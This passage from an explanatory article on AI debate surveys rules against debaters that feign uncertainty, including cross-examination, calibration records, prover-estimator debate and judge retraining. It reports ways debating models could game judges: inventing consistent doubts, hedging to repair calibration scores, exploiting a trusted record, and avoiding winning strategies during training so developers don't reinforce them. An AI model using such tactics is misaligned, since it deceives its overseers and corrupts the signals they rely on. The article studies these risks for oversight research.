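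The method has some theoretical support. With perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. The practical evidence is weaker. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several examples but did not measure its effect on judges' accuracy. Because their debaters were people, who can't be copied as AI models easily can, they had to approximate the rule with teams of two or by replaying parts of a debate.

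Cross-examination exposes inconsistency, but a debater could prepare a consistent story about a doubt it doesn't have. Barnes and colleagues expect that any strategy that defeats the method would probably involve some evasion. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a system where a verifier questions another model to estimate how far to trust its answer. The system relies on the model defending its genuine best answer, and a strategic model could make the signal useless or even reverse it.

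The rules could also be unfair to an honest debater that is unsure. They let the questioner ask the same question about ten times and quote any one of the answers. If an honest debater gives a different answer 10% of the time, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would be fairer, and would also reveal roughly how unsure the debater was.

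### Tracking calibration over many debates

Developers could give each debater a reputation by recording the probabilities it states and whether its claims turn out to be true, then showing that record to the judge. The judge could then trust overconfident debaters less, just as people trust confident witnesses less after learning they were wrong.

Scoring debaters on calibration alone could teach them to feign doubt. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that, on all the calibration measures known before it, always stating the average success rate does at least as well as honest reporting. In its example, the error of a forecaster that always says 50% shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, while an honest forecaster, whose probabilities vary, has an error of at least 1/3. This can happen because the standard measure groups forecasts by their stated value. If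 every honest forecast is a slightly different number, each group contains only one outcome, so a forecast of 60% misses by either 40 or 60 percentage points.

Debaters could also hedge to repair their calibration records. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites earlier findings that forecasters can lower their calibration error by taking their past results into account. For example, if only half of a debater's "70%" claims have turned out to be true, it can improve its record by saying "70%" about claims it is certain of. Judging debaters by their records therefore encourages this kind of feigned uncertainty.

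Researchers have designed measures that reduce this incentive. They call a measure truthful if an honest forecaster's error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest error anyone could achieve, plus a small allowance. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes a truthful measure that calculates the error on a random subset of the forecasts. Averaging a proper score over many debates would be simpler.

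Any such record takes a long time to build. With 100 settled claims at a stated confidence of 60%, the measured success rate is typically off by about five points, so a ten-point bias is only just detectable. Covering ten levels of confidence would take 1,000 settled claims, or 500 debates with two checked claims each, and the debater would keep changing in the meantime. In self-play, both debaters are the same model and have the same record, so the record doesn't help the judge decide which to believe. A debater could also build a good record on claims developers can settle, then exploit it on claims they can't.

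### Putting probabilities into the game

These rules all add to a debate in which each side argues its own case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the game so that only one player states probabilities. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

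Suppose Bob says there is a 70% chance that the dam's concrete was weak, and Alice says this is too low. She breaks the subclaim into smaller claims, such as that the core samples were typical and that the laboratory tested them properly, and Bob gives a probability for each. If these probabilities imply a 90% chance that the concrete was weak, Alice's expected gain is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If they imply 60%, her expected loss is 0.1. Both amounts are multiplied by a weight for that round, and Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. In the last round, a human judgment on a very small claim replaces Bob's new estimate.

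Alice gets no reward for sounding humble. But Bob has a reason to understate his first estimate, because Alice also gets a small reward if a random draw weighted by that estimate matches her answer. If he understates it, he must either correct himself later, which rewards Alice, or continue until a human decides. The weights grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover more than she lost earlier.

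The design is meant to help an honest debater that knows an argument is flawed but can't find the flaw, as in the RSA-2048 example. Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob can't locate the mistake.

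Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable, and that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if small errors in the subclaims, each with probability at most ε, change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Flaws in a quarter of the favorable studies could reduce that share to half, which gives ρ = 4. The team later fixed an error in the first version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

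The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments, so it misses conclusions that depend on a delicate chain of steps. Training may also take many debates, because the number needed for a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates, ignoring constant factors. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

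These results are mathematical, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, outlined a safety case based on this protocol. According to the outline, the case still needs stable arguments, people who can reliably judge the final small claims, and evidence that the models aren't avoiding winning strategies during training to keep developers from reinforcing those strategies. Systematic human errors about the small claims would still affect the rewards.

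### Retraining the judge

Developers could keep an ordinary debate and update the judge as debaters learn to exploit it. The closest experiment is in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family solved school mathematics problems in two roles, a helpful one rewarded for convincing right answers and a "sneaky" one rewarded for convincing wrong answers. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier, smaller than the solver, on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the solver against it.

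The verifier with a hundredth of the solver's computing power became harder to fool, and after the first round no attack on it succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the solver's computing power remained vulnerable for several rounds. With a different reward, progress was uneven, and the sneaky solver needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1. A verifier as large as the solver did not become more robust, perhaps because the solver could predict its mistakes.

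Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern with reward models. They retrained a reward model four times on a language model's latest answers, using a larger model in place of human raters. The language model exploited the reward model less with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

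These results suggest that retraining gradually settles instead of cycling, at least over a few rounds. Kenton and colleagues also found no clear cycling when they matched debaters from nearby stages of training, but their judge never changed. Hedging could still produce a cycle. If a retrained judge stopped crediting "I may be wrong", debaters would stop feigning it, and only sincere uses would remain. The next judge would then learn to trust the phrase again, and debaters would go back to feigning it. A judge trained on data from all earlier rounds should be less prone to this, because that data would still include the old feigned hedges.

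Stability alone does not guarantee honesty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a scorer and a model that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors unless developers use outside information about what is right. Kirchner and colleagues had that information in the form of correct answers. With such labels, developers could train the judge on pairs in which hedging favors the wrong side, much as Zhou and colleagues did with assertiveness when they built JudgeBiasBench. Developers would need as many pairs in which the honest side hedges, or the judge would learn to distrust hedges. Even a well-trained judge may end up ignoring sincere hedges along with feigned ones if the two look the same in the transcript.

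A stronger judge might need less retraining. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that didn't reason exploited them severely. Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Their scores rose faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, when the models had probably found effective ways to earn high rewards. Since the larger judge was also a language model, those methods may have worked on both judges without improving the answers. Carro and colleagues propose panels of varied judges, which should help if the judges have different weaknesses but not if they all reward a humble tone.

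### What each rule needs

The table ranks the rules by how hard their requirements are to meet in debate training, starting with the easiest.

| Rule | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Removing hedges | Only a better judge: an editor that recognizes hedges without changing the facts |
| Cross-examination | Access to the model: earlier copies of each debater to question |
| Repeated sampling | Access to the model: many neutral answers that training has not distorted |
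| Prover–estimator debate | Only a better judge, but one that is reliable on very small claims, and stable arguments |
| Scoring a sample of claims | Checkable claims, including some that are expensive to settle |
| Tracking calibration | Checkable claims, hundreds or more for each debater |
| Retraining the judge | Checkable claims, with new ones each time the debaters adapt |

Access to the model is an easy requirement to meet because developers who train debaters already have it. An outside evaluator who sees only transcripts could not sample the model repeatedly or question earlier copies of it. Checkable claims are the hardest requirement to meet on the questions debate is meant for. Developers could use the last three rules on practice questions with known answers, but debaters might learn to recognize those questions and feign doubt only on the others.
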